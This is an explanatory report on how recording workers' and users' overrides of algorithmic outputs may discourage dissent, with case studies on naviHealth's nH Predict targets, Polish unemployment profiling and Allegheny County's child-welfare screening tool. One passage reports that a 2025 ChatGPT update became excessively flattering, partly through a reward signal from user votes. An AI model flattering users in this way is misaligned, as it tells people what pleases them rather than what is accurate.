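# How logging user refusals in AI systems can chill dissent and feedback

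## What refusal records are and how they could silence users

A refusal record is any stored trace that a person declined, flagged or overrode an AI system's output. Pressing thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer creates one, as does approving a loan that the bank's software marked for rejection. The term does not cover an AI model refusing a user's request. Developers read these records to find errors, and employers and regulators read them to check that someone is actually supervising the system. The records also show who disagreed and how often, so people who expect them to be reviewed may decide it is easier to accept the output than to object.

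Researchers don't know how much this happens. They have run very few direct experiments on refusal records, so most of the evidence comes from similar situations, such as when people know that a government is watching them, and some of it is anecdotal.

### Four kinds of refusal

Declining means not taking up what the system offers, as when a user dismisses an email program's suggested reply and types another. A flag is a user's report that an output is wrong, harmful or unwanted, such as pressing thumbs-down when a chatbot gives the wrong bus time. An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, as when a pharmacist fills a prescription that the software advised holding back. An inferred refusal is disagreement that someone deduces from results or behaviour, without the user explicitly refusing. For example, a van's GPS trace may show that the driver took back streets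 when the routing software recommended the motorway.

In real work, a response to an AI recommendation isn't always a clear acceptance or refusal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives air traffic controllers several ways to respond. They can accept the recommendation, override it, adjust its parameters, check with a pilot or supervisor, switch off the function, or escalate the problem. If a controller doubts a recommendation, checks with the pilot, and then accepts it, a log that records only "accepted" or "overridden" would show plain agreement.

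Inference has the opposite weakness, since it can find disagreement where there was none. The van driver, for example, may have needed petrol. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a design guide for AI products, classes the number of times a user accepts or rejects recommendations as "implicit feedback", and warns that what people do is often a poor indicator of what they want.

### An invented log entry

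Suppose a housing association uses an AI system to rank repair requests by urgency, and a clerk disagrees with one of the rankings. The log might hold this:

| Field | Entry | Value for fixing the model |
|---|---|---|
| User | r.lindqvist, repairs desk | Almost none |
| Time | 14 March 2026, 16:52:07 | The date helps to show which version of the model was running; the seconds add nothing |
| Output | "Damp in bedroom, flat 12. Priority low. Visit within 60 days." | Essential |
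| Action | Override: priority changed to urgent | Essential |
| Typed reason | "Baby in the flat has asthma. It always misses this, I've told Dan twice." | The most useful field of all |

A developer can see from the output and the action that something went wrong, and learn from the typed reason what it was. Beyond identifying the clerk, the user field only lets the developer see whether ten complaints came from one person or from ten. A code in place of the name would serve that purpose. Such data are pseudonymised, meaning that someone who holds the key can still link the codes to people.

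Deleting the user field would not make the entry anonymous. If only one clerk was on the desk at 16:52, the time identifies them, and anyone who knows Dan can work out who it was from the typed reason. The typed reason is the best evidence about the model, but it also exposes the most about the people involved, including a child's medical condition.

Data minimisation is the principle of collecting, keeping and sharing only the personal data that a stated purpose needs, so the purpose determines which fields a log should keep. A log used to repair the model can omit names, but one used to check whether supervisors do their job arguably has to include them. The European Union's AI Act imposes logging duties on some systems. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, lists an operator ID, the timestamp, the output and a reference to the input among the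 fields whose absence makes a log defective.

### One record, several uses

The most obvious use of these records is debugging. The developer groups the overrides by type of request, sees that clerks keep raising the priority of requests about damp, and looks for the cause.

Training goes further by feeding the refusals back into the model as a signal, which can have large effects. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) recount how a 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI said one contributing factor was an extra reward signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

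Auditors want the records so they can reconstruct who decided what. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording human approvals, overrides and corrections for auditing, incident analysis and system improvement, and also to "assign responsibility across human and AI participants". The last purpose differs from the others because the same records could then be used to hold people responsible for their decisions.

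Hospitals and software companies could also use refusal logs in their legal defence. If a patient comes to harm after a nurse follows a faulty recommendation, either could cite the log to argue that the nurse should have overridden it. Californian legislators tried to block this argument with a bill called AB 2575. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill would have barred developers and users of a health care AI tool from arguing that a worker's failure to override it broke the chain of liability. It would also have prohibited retaliation against workers who override the technology or comply with it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) counts it as one of only two losses among the nine AI bills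 that unions had pushed for.

A manager can also use the same data to appraise staff, by counting overrides per clerk rather than per type of request, as the developer did. Say the clerk in the example overrides 30% of rankings and the rest of the desk overrides 10%. The clerk may be careless, or may handle the oldest buildings, where the model performs worst. The manager can't tell which from the percentages alone.

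At that point the refusal record has become a surveillance signal, meaning data used to judge, rank or act against the person it describes. This can happen without anyone planning it. The association may have collected the overrides in good faith to repair its software, and a new manager may find them two years later and use them this way.

### Why oversight needs people who object

Putting a person in charge of an AI system helps only if that person will sometimes call the output wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes this point in a paper on human oversight (EDPS, 2025) and names four conditions for oversight to work: operators need a means to intervene, the information to judge the output, the agency to act on their judgment, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS argues that operators may hold back from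 overriding a system because they fear what follows if it later proves right. This fear removes their agency but leaves the other three conditions in place, so the oversight still looks complete on paper.

Accepting a recommendation is also risky because, according to the same paper, blame after a failure often falls on the individual at the controls. But an operator who accepted a bad recommendation can at least share the blame, while one who overrode a good recommendation bears it alone. That difference seems likely to push cautious people towards agreement even when nobody has threatened them.

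A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful or desirable conduct because they fear the consequences of being observed. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which citizens' self-censorship depends on how much an authority can see, how much dissent it tolerates and how severely it punishes. Logging refusals increases how much the authority can see. In the model, this can increase silence even when the rules and penalties stay the same. Applying the model to an office is an analogy, but it explains why a manager's sincere promise of tolerance might not cancel the effect of a new log.

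A chilling effect would lower the reporting rate, the share of bad outputs that users flag or override. If a system produces 100 bad rankings in a month and clerks challenge 40 of them, the rate is 40%. In practice the deployer (the organisation using the system in its own work, not the provider that supplies it) sees the 40 challenges but doesn't know how many rankings were bad. A drop in challenges can therefore mean either that the model has improved or that staff are reporting a smaller share of its errors.

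### The argument in five claims

The case that refusal records silence people runs as follows:

1. Organisations record refusals against names.
2. They, or others who obtain the records, can use them against those people.
3. People expect this.
4. They therefore refuse or report less.
5. Oversight loses information that it needs.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and it is easy to slide from a well-supported one to a poorly supported one without noticing.

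Log formats, product documentation and users' requests for their own data can show whether an organisation records names, though finding that one system never stores an identifier settles the question only for that system. The frameworks above are direct evidence of what designers think a log should contain, but weaker evidence of what deployed systems do. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a system records names. Most of the products that Frik and colleagues inspected gave users no information about who would see their feedback or whether it would include a user ID.

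It is nearly self-evident that refusal records could hurt people. An appraisal, disciplinary letter or court filing that cites someone's overrides would show that they do. Strict barriers between the log and managers, together with years without such a case, would count against it. The American company naviHealth, which measured case managers against an algorithm, is among the closest examples. In some workplaces, other people learn of a refusal before any log reveals it. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento who was sure that a sepsis alert had failed to account for her patient's leukaemia but needed a physician's approval to override it. This single anecdote shows that she had to disclose her disagreement, but not that she was punished for it.

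Logging refusals would not silence users if most of them didn't know or didn't care what happened to the records. Surveys could test this by asking users what they believe happens to a refusal. The evidence so far is mixed. Frik and colleagues showed 13 eBay users a feedback form with a switch for withholding their user ID. Most were not very concerned about giving feedback under their own identity, and some preferred to include the ID so that the company could follow up. A few doubted that the switch would do anything. This is direct evidence about flags, and it weakens the argument that logging silences users, though the group was tiny and eBay does not employ its customers.

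Some people with more to lose fear that what they tell a chatbot could be used against them. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), some participants feared that the government could subpoena their chatbot conversations about abortion, or that the chatbot would flag them. One person interviewed for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) worried about "being reported" for voicing political dissatisfaction. These fears are about what people tell a chatbot, not whether they reject its answers, so the setting is at best similar to refusal logging.

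The most important claim, that people refuse less when their names are recorded, needs an experiment. It could give two groups the same tool with the same planted errors, tell one group that their names will go into the record, and compare how often each group reports errors. A lower rate in the named group would confirm the claim. An equal or higher rate would refute it, and a higher rate is plausible. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a formal model in which relying on an algorithm signals a lack of skill. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, every override would mark the worker as skilled, so less skilled workers have a reason to override it too. Workers then override too often, sometimes when their own information is worse than the algorithm's. Being watched could therefore make people refuse more or less, depending on whether their boss admires independence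 or compliance.

Even if people do go quiet, oversight suffers only if nobody else would have caught the errors. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of decisions, perhaps 10%, and planting artificial errors to keep operators alert. Silence does little harm if such checks find the same faults, but a great deal if only the person who knows about the baby with asthma could spot them. The missing overrides may also have been bad ones. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. That is a reason to worry less about lost overrides, but not about lost flags, since a mistaken flag changes no decision.

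### The case for keeping the records

The figure about judges exists only because somebody recorded the overrides and checked the results. Without records, nobody can show that overrides happen at all. The EDPS paper cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate could mean that the system is good, or that officers are inattentive or afraid to override it. The rate alone can't show which explanation is right, but without it nobody would know to investigate.

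Records can also protect staff. The paper describes employees in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that automated the recovery of supposed welfare overpayments, passing debt notices without proper review under targets that rewarded volume. A log of rapid approvals with almost no overrides would be good evidence of that kind of pressure. A nurse who objected but had to comply anyway needs a record of her objection with her name on it.

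So the same recorded name that exposes a person to a hostile manager also clears them after an accident. The EDPS checklist reflects this conflict. It calls for institutions to record and analyse every override, and suggests override frequency as a performance indicator for oversight. It also calls for operators to be able to halt the whole system "without risk of reprisal". As worded, that protection covers stopping the system but does not mention overriding a single decision, which most operators would do most often.

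The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill on AI in health care that Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced, would let employers use override data to review how the AI performs, but not share data on a specific clinician or on a group whose members someone could reasonably identify. Its definition of override data sensibly includes records of clinicians following the AI as well as overriding it, since a list of everyone who complied reveals who didn't. The bill would also forbid employers from giving a clinician a bad performance review for a proper override. But the ban on sharing would not apply in malpractice and negligence cases, so a clinician deciding whether to override would still have to consider that either side could use the record in court.

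## NaviHealth: case managers measured against an algorithm

NaviHealth is an American company that manages older patients' care after they leave hospital. It works for insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's Medicare scheme. In 2022 and 2023 it scored its case managers on how closely their patients' nursing-home stays matched the predictions of an algorithm called nH Predict. A case manager who thought a prediction was too short and got the patient more time received a worse score.

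UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that it renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024. Most of what outsiders know about the targets comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, whose 2023 articles appear on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

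### What the algorithm estimated and who could deny payment

A case manager typed in the patient's diagnosis and other illnesses, then answered questions such as how much trouble the patient had eating with a spoon. The software compared the patient with 6 million earlier patients in its database and estimated how many days the patient would need in the nursing home. It estimated 17 days for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The software also estimates how much therapy a patient will need and the risk of a return to hospital, according to UnitedHealth Group's court brief, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

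The estimate reflects how long similar patients stayed, which is not quite the same as how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that stays also depend on family support, access to the home and what patients can afford. Patients who are sicker than average for their comparison group will tend to stay longer than estimated even when nothing unusual happens.

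Case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists. They collected medical records, talked to families and nursing homes, and used the estimate to help schedule reviews of whether the patient still qualified for coverage. UnitedHealth Group's brief says a coordinator can approve more days but cannot deny them. If the coordinator can't establish that the care is medically necessary, the case goes to a medical director, a physician who can deny payment.

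Former case managers described less freedom than the brief does. They told STAT that physician reviewers had the final say on whether a patient got more care, and that most requests for extra time failed. The accounts may differ because the brief describes the policy, while the former staff describe how it worked in practice. In both accounts, a case manager had to decide whether to press for more days.

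### How the target worked

In 2022, naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected. For 2023, it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The company pooled the days across patients. In STAT's example, ten patients with projections totaling 100 days could stay no more than 101 days combined under the 2023 target. The 2022 target would have allowed 103.

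Suppose nine of the ten go home on the predicted day, and the tenth catches pneumonia and stays an extra week. The total is 107 days, 7% over. To get back to 101, the case manager would need the other nine to leave a combined six days early. A larger caseload doesn't help much. One case manager had 27 patients. If nH Predict had given each of them 17 days, the projections would total 459 days, and the allowance would be about four and a half days for all of them combined.

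The 2023 goal also counted "short stays", in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document didn't mention them. If naviHealth had left them out before, the change from 3% to 1% was somewhat less severe than it looks, because every short stay frees up days for another patient. Counting short stays would also mean that a patient rushed back to hospital on the second day improved the case manager's score.

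A case manager's disagreement could appear in these figures without an explicit override. The company knew the projected and actual days, and a case manager who kept winning extra time for patients would show a surplus. The score therefore works as an inferred refusal, but it is unreliable. It also rises when a patient catches pneumonia, so a case manager who accepted the predictions could look like a dissenter. It stays level when a case manager argues for more time and a physician turns the request down, because the patient still leaves on schedule, so it could miss someone who objected every week.

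NaviHealth also tracked scores by individual case manager. A 2023 staff presentation showed month by month how case managers had done against the 1% target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager in Georgia, said the company also counted patients' appeals against payment denials by case manager. She recalled a supervisor telling her that her appeals were high and asking whether she had found out why patients were appealing. If she is right, a patient's refusal to accept a denial also counted against the employee who had handled the case.

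NaviHealth wanted case managers to ask patients for their reasons. One former case manager refused, saying such a call was "almost like a threat". A spokesperson said the company wasn't trying to intimidate anyone and asked so it could resolve problems and improve its service.

### What former staff described

Staff were objecting before the targets that STAT documented were in place. In 2021, employees in at least two states complained in internal messages that physician reviewers were cutting off patients whom the employees had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare classes as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told staff to keep documenting their cases as best they could. A senior clinical manager later told STAT that the company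 was unaware of these complaints.

Former employees also said that managers questioned attempts to keep patients past the predicted date, and asked whether employees who tried repeatedly needed retraining. Several of these former employees thought the algorithm was useful for understanding a patient's likely needs, and blamed the way the company applied it.

Ross and Herman's article on the 1% target drew on internal documents and interviews with three former case managers, two of them anonymous. The former case managers said that missing the target could get them disciplined and possibly fired, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Lynch is the only one whose dismissal the article describes. NaviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023. She said it was for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her daily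 caseload. The company had put her on a performance plan and given her chances to improve.

Her dismissal is the closest example in the reporting of an employee losing a job over an inferred refusal, but her late paperwork makes it hard to interpret. NaviHealth might have dismissed her for the paperwork alone, or it might have tolerated late paperwork from someone with a better length-of-stay score.

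### The company's reply

UnitedHealth told STAT it was false that naviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave employees incentives to do so. It said that medical directors make all adverse coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria, "not a tool or a performance goal tied to any single quality metric". It also said that it reviews employees on many factors related to the overall quality of their work, not solely on how closely they keep to the projected stay. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target drew on company-wide data and was one of several metrics. If a case manager missed it, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look more closely at possible reasons, but they wouldn't apply the target to an individual patient's care or judge an employee on it in isolation.

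The company calls nH Predict a guide that lets staff arrange home care or safety equipment before the patient leaves. UnitedHealth Group has also offered to provide documents showing that medical directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny.

The spokesperson explained the 1% figure but did not dispute it or the other main facts about the target. Even if the target was one of several metrics, it could still contribute to someone being fired, as Lynch says it did in her case.

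The point about medical directors is also weaker than it first appears. By the company's own account, a coordinator can approve more days without involving a physician, but one who is worried about her score can refer the case to a medical director instead. If the director then denies payment, a physician has made the decision, as the company says, but the target has influenced which cases the physician sees.

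### Did the target silence anyone?

The internal documents are direct evidence that a deployer scored its staff on how far they deviated from an algorithm's output. The evidence that this had a chilling effect is anecdotal. It comes from a handful of former employees of a company that now has about 2,000 care coordinators, and people who left unhappy are probably more willing to talk to reporters. The most relevant remark in STAT's reporting is that most requests for extensions failed, "if case managers dared to ask for extensions at all".

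To measure a chilling effect, a researcher would need to know how often case managers asked for more time for similar patients before and after the target tightened, or how often staff without a target asked. Ross and Herman had neither figure, so several things could explain what they reported. Case managers may have been afraid for their jobs. They may also have stopped asking because physicians kept refusing, which would have happened without any scores. UnitedHealth also standardised training after the takeover, and workloads were heavy. The case manager with 27 patients had handled 40 in one recent week, and said it was impossible to process everyone correctly.

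Some of the evidence points against a chilling effect. Staff complained openly in 2021. In 2023, the case managers in the presentation met the target early in the year, but their figures gradually rose above it in the summer. They may have kept pressing for longer stays, or their patients may simply have been sicker or won more appeals.

A 2024 Senate report found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, more than doubled its denial rate for post-acute claims after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). That increase doesn't show that case managers stopped objecting, because denials would also rise if physicians became stricter. The target probably made some case managers give way, but how many did, and how many patients it affected, is unknown.

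### The Lokken lawsuit

Better evidence may come from a lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, on the day STAT published its article on the 1% target. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of medical professionals to deny care. The first plaintiffs were the families of two patients who had died, according to Becker's, and living patients had joined them by April 2024.

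Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set the 1% target to limit employees' discretion, and that it disciplines and dismisses those who deviate. This doesn't corroborate the reporting, because one of the two relevant paragraphs cites STAT and the other is pleaded on "information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs believe it but can't yet prove it. The company denies both paragraphs in full in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The first of the two combines the target, the motive and the discipline, so the denial doesn't show which of the three the company disputes.

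On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The company had said in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining issue is whether it kept that promise. Whether case managers felt able to disagree matters only as evidence on that issue, so the court could decide the case without ruling on whether the target silenced them.

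The plaintiffs then asked for records of how naviHealth appraised, paid and disciplined its employees. UnitedHealth Group offered the criteria it used to evaluate medical directors but resisted providing the metrics for care coordinators. It argued that coordinators can't deny care, so their targets could not show that physicians had relied on nH Predict. It also argued that disciplinary files are private and that searching them would mean opening each one by hand across at least three databases.

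Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins partly agreed. In her order of 9 March 2026, she refused to make the company produce disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees, but found the documents on post-acute care coordinators "directly relevant". She ordered the company to produce appraisal, pay and discipline records since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. She also ordered it to give the plaintiffs the names, phone numbers and last known addresses of staff involved in ending coverage for a sample of 300 patients.

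The start date matters because UnitedHealthcare's plans only began using nH Predict in July 2019. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota held that any change in incentives, discipline or appraisal after that point was relevant, so the records might supply part of the missing comparison. The comparison would be rough because NaviHealth was already using the algorithm for other insurers before then, and the 2020 takeover changed much else about the work.

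Supervisors used variance figures to pressure case managers to comply, and those figures may now help to prove that the pressure existed. If naviHealth had never calculated a variance for each person, supervisors would have had less to pressure them with and the plaintiffs would have fewer records to request. The company's privacy argument protects employees who don't want strangers to read their reprimands, but it also protects the employer that wrote them. Even if the personnel records are produced, a supervisor's quiet warning about someone's numbers could be missing, because UnitedHealth Group says that managers' notes are not part of those records and that informal reprimands may not appear in them.

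The company missed the first deadline for the documents. Its lawyers blamed the volume of data and "records going back nearly nine years", InsuranceNewsNet reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. By late September, the suit had forced the company to turn over internal information, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

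The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May. Those dates may slip, because at a hearing on 1 September Elkins let the company amend its answer, moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026).

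### What jurors make of a doctor who disagreed with AI

NaviHealth's case managers had to worry about their supervisors, and clinicians whose disagreement with an AI system is on record may also have to worry about a jury. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (NEJM AI, 2025). They asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in an invented malpractice case. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in the version shown to 652 of them, and a cancer in the version shown to the other 682.

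The researchers randomly assigned participants to learn that the radiologist had used no AI, that the AI had also found nothing, or that the AI had flagged the abnormality. Two further groups also learned how often the AI made the relevant kind of error. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient against the radiologist.

| What the jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
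|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and how often it misses | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and how often it raises false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist fared about 17 percentage points worse in the first case and 14 in the second after disagreeing with a correct AI than after using no AI. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong helped the radiologist little, and those differences were small enough to be chance. This supports the EDPS's worry that operators hold back from overriding a system in case it later proves right.

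A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason to go along with the AI's flags, even doubtful ones, and order more scans. This is an inference, since the experiment measured jurors' opinions, not doctors' behaviour. It also didn't include a case where a radiologist followed a false alarm and harmed a patient through needless treatment. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses and argue with each other before deciding.

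The false-alarm figures helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain bleed case, but in the cancer case the drop was under six points, which could be chance. A clinician on trial would therefore want the AI's error rate in evidence alongside the record of her disagreement. NaviHealth's case managers had no such figure to show their supervisors. When STAT asked, the company could not point to any peer-reviewed study of how accurately nH Predict forecast discharge dates.

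## Overrides recorded in Polish job centres and Allegheny County

NaviHealth gave its case managers a target, but two public agencies that recorded when staff departed from an algorithm published no target for agreement. Polish job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into groups, and staff changed the result in fewer than one case in a hundred. On the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supervisors rejected about a fifth of the software's strongest recommendations. Some of the clearest accounts of staff feeling watched come from Allegheny County, so the difference in rates doesn't show that only the Polish staff were afraid to object.

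### How Poland sorted its unemployed

The Polish tool was a questionnaire with 24 questions, and every possible answer had a score. The software filled in eight answers from records the job centre already held, such as age, education, length of unemployment and missed appointments. After an interview, a counsellor entered the other 16, including what the person would do to improve their chances of finding work. The software then calculated two values, "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", and used them to assign the person one of three profiles.

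People in the first profile had the best prospects and could get a limited range of help, including subsidies to start a business. The second profile gave access to the widest range of services. People in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, got very little, because the rules shut them out of the regular programmes and job centres rarely ran the special ones meant for them. They had no right of appeal. They could also hardly spot a mistake, because the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the possible answers from them. In practice it was up to the counsellor to correct a wrong profile.

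A counsellor could change a profile by overriding the software, which recorded the change and asked for a typed justification. It also displayed a warning highlighted in green that counsellors "should remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". According to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one.

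Those two figures are compatible. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If each counsellor profiled that many, an override rate of 0.58% works out to between one and two changes per counsellor, or about three for each counsellor who made any. Half the counsellors knew how to override the software and had been willing to do it, but few can have done so often.

### Fear, haste, trust or agreement

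Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give two reasons for the reluctance. Writing the justification took time, and the ministry could inspect the changes. The software imposed both at once, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Separating them would require comparing job centres where counsellors could change a profile without explaining it with others where they had to explain it but the ministry couldn't inspect the changes.

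Lack of time could explain a lot, even if staff were not afraid. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and about 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. One short-staffed job centre processed 60 to 70 people a day. A justification that took two minutes to write would have lengthened the average interview by more than a third.

There is also evidence that being watched made counsellors reluctant to overrule the algorithm. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska used interviews, documents and statistics to study why even counsellors who were critical of the algorithm hesitated to overrule it, and they list "electronic surveillance" among the policy-level factors. Local authorities ran the job centres, so the ministry wasn't the counsellors' employer. It could examine a change but had no direct authority over the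 person who made it. A counsellor who feared consequences would have had to expect local managers to act on the ministry's objections.

Trust in the computer is a poor explanation for why job centre staff as a whole accepted its results. *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (GISWatch, 2019) describes an official evaluation in which 44% of staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. Yet many staff treated the computer as the ultimate decision maker. Someone can think a tool is useless and still accept its result because accepting it is less trouble.

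Real agreement is more plausible than the 44% suggests, because counsellors entered two thirds of the answers themselves. The questions were vague and the list of answers had gaps, so counsellors could often use their own judgement. For example, the 22 listed reasons for difficulty in finding work did not include homelessness, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. A counsellor at one office described making sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their automatic score.

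A counsellor who chose the answers to get a particular profile had no need to override the result. The 2022 article found that staff worked around the algorithm this way without openly correcting it. The override log would then show agreement, even if the counsellor had disagreed with the software and got the profile they wanted.

Some counsellors may not have cared which profile a person got. One called it "a big plus" that she didn't have to look after people in the third profile, which left her more time for those she could help. Job centres also had too few places on their programmes, so moving someone into the second profile might not have got them any help.

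More overrides would not necessarily have helped the unemployed. Training materials told counsellors that they could change a profile when a person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers. This made distrust of the jobseeker, rather than of the software, one approved reason to override, because the ministry was worried about people gaming the questionnaire.

In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) groups the influences on counsellors into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Drawing on a mixed-methods study of the Polish system, she argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on computers and neglected their work setting. Fear of the ministry's inspections belongs under policy, and lack of time under organisation. Trust in the computer presumably depends both on the technology and on how far counsellors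 see the decision as part of their professional role.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A ministry could almost immediately stop inspecting changes recorded under counsellors' names, but giving counsellors more time would require hiring more of them. A list of causes doesn't show how many of the missing overrides each one accounts for. Poland can no longer test this because the government abandoned profiling in 2019, a year after the constitutional court ruled against the law behind the system.

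### The score on the Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016. When a teacher or relative reports that a child may be at risk, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, including physical abuse, so the tool can influence only the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect.

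The tool calculates a score from 1 to 20 using county records, such as those of a family's earlier contact with child welfare and the criminal justice system. Its first version, in use until November 2018, combined two models. One estimated the risk that someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The other estimated the risk that the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did. Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.

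Staff can disagree with most scores without a special procedure. But if a child scores 18 or more on the foster care model, the software labels the report a mandatory screen-in, meaning the county should investigate. Only a supervisor can override that label, and must document the reasons. Supervisors overrode the label for 21.0% of the children who had it, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022).

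That 21% isn't comparable with Poland's 0.58%, because the Polish figure covers every profile, while the American one covers only the strongest recommendations. About 29% of children in the reports where staff had a choice scored high enough for the label, so overrides affected roughly 6% of all those children, which is still about ten times the Polish rate.

Part of the remaining difference may come from the design of the tools. When a tool relies on subjective entries by staff, they can get the result they want without an override. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) counts such entries among the weaknesses of older, manual checklists because they can bias the result. Polish counsellors had 16 of them, while Allegheny's call screeners had very few because the AFST takes most of its data directly from county databases. One of those few was the type of allegation. *Improving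 Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) quotes a worker who did not want to "go super crazy on allegations" if that would unfairly drive up the score.

### When the scores were wrong

A technical fault let researchers check whether Allegheny's staff were right to disagree with the model. From August 2016 to December 2017, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared both versions with staff decisions on 11,802 reports.

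Staff overrode 34% of the mandatory labels they saw. When the label was there only because of the fault, they overrode 43%. (The first figure is higher than the 21% above, perhaps because Cheng and colleagues counted children, covered a longer period and used the corrected scores.)

The staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The findings mostly supported their decisions. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others in that band.

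Staff could do this because they had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records themselves, which still had the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, gives some reason for doubt. It found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived.

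This is direct evidence from real decisions, but it doesn't show that staff caught most errors. They still investigated 57% of the reports with a false mandatory label. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since a corrected score below the threshold doesn't mean that the child was safe. Below the highest scores, staff were not much better at spotting an overestimate than if they had followed the displayed score. Because the researchers studied past decisions, they couldn't vary one condition at a time to find out what had helped.

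The county could vindicate its staff only because it had recorded the score that staff saw, the information needed to recalculate it, the decision, and what happened to the family afterwards. None of the comparisons above requires a worker's name.

### Who narrowed the racial gap?

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions Allegheny staff made while using the tool with a hypothetical policy based only on the tool's scores. Under that policy, every child with a score of 15 or more would be investigated, and nobody else would be.

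| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
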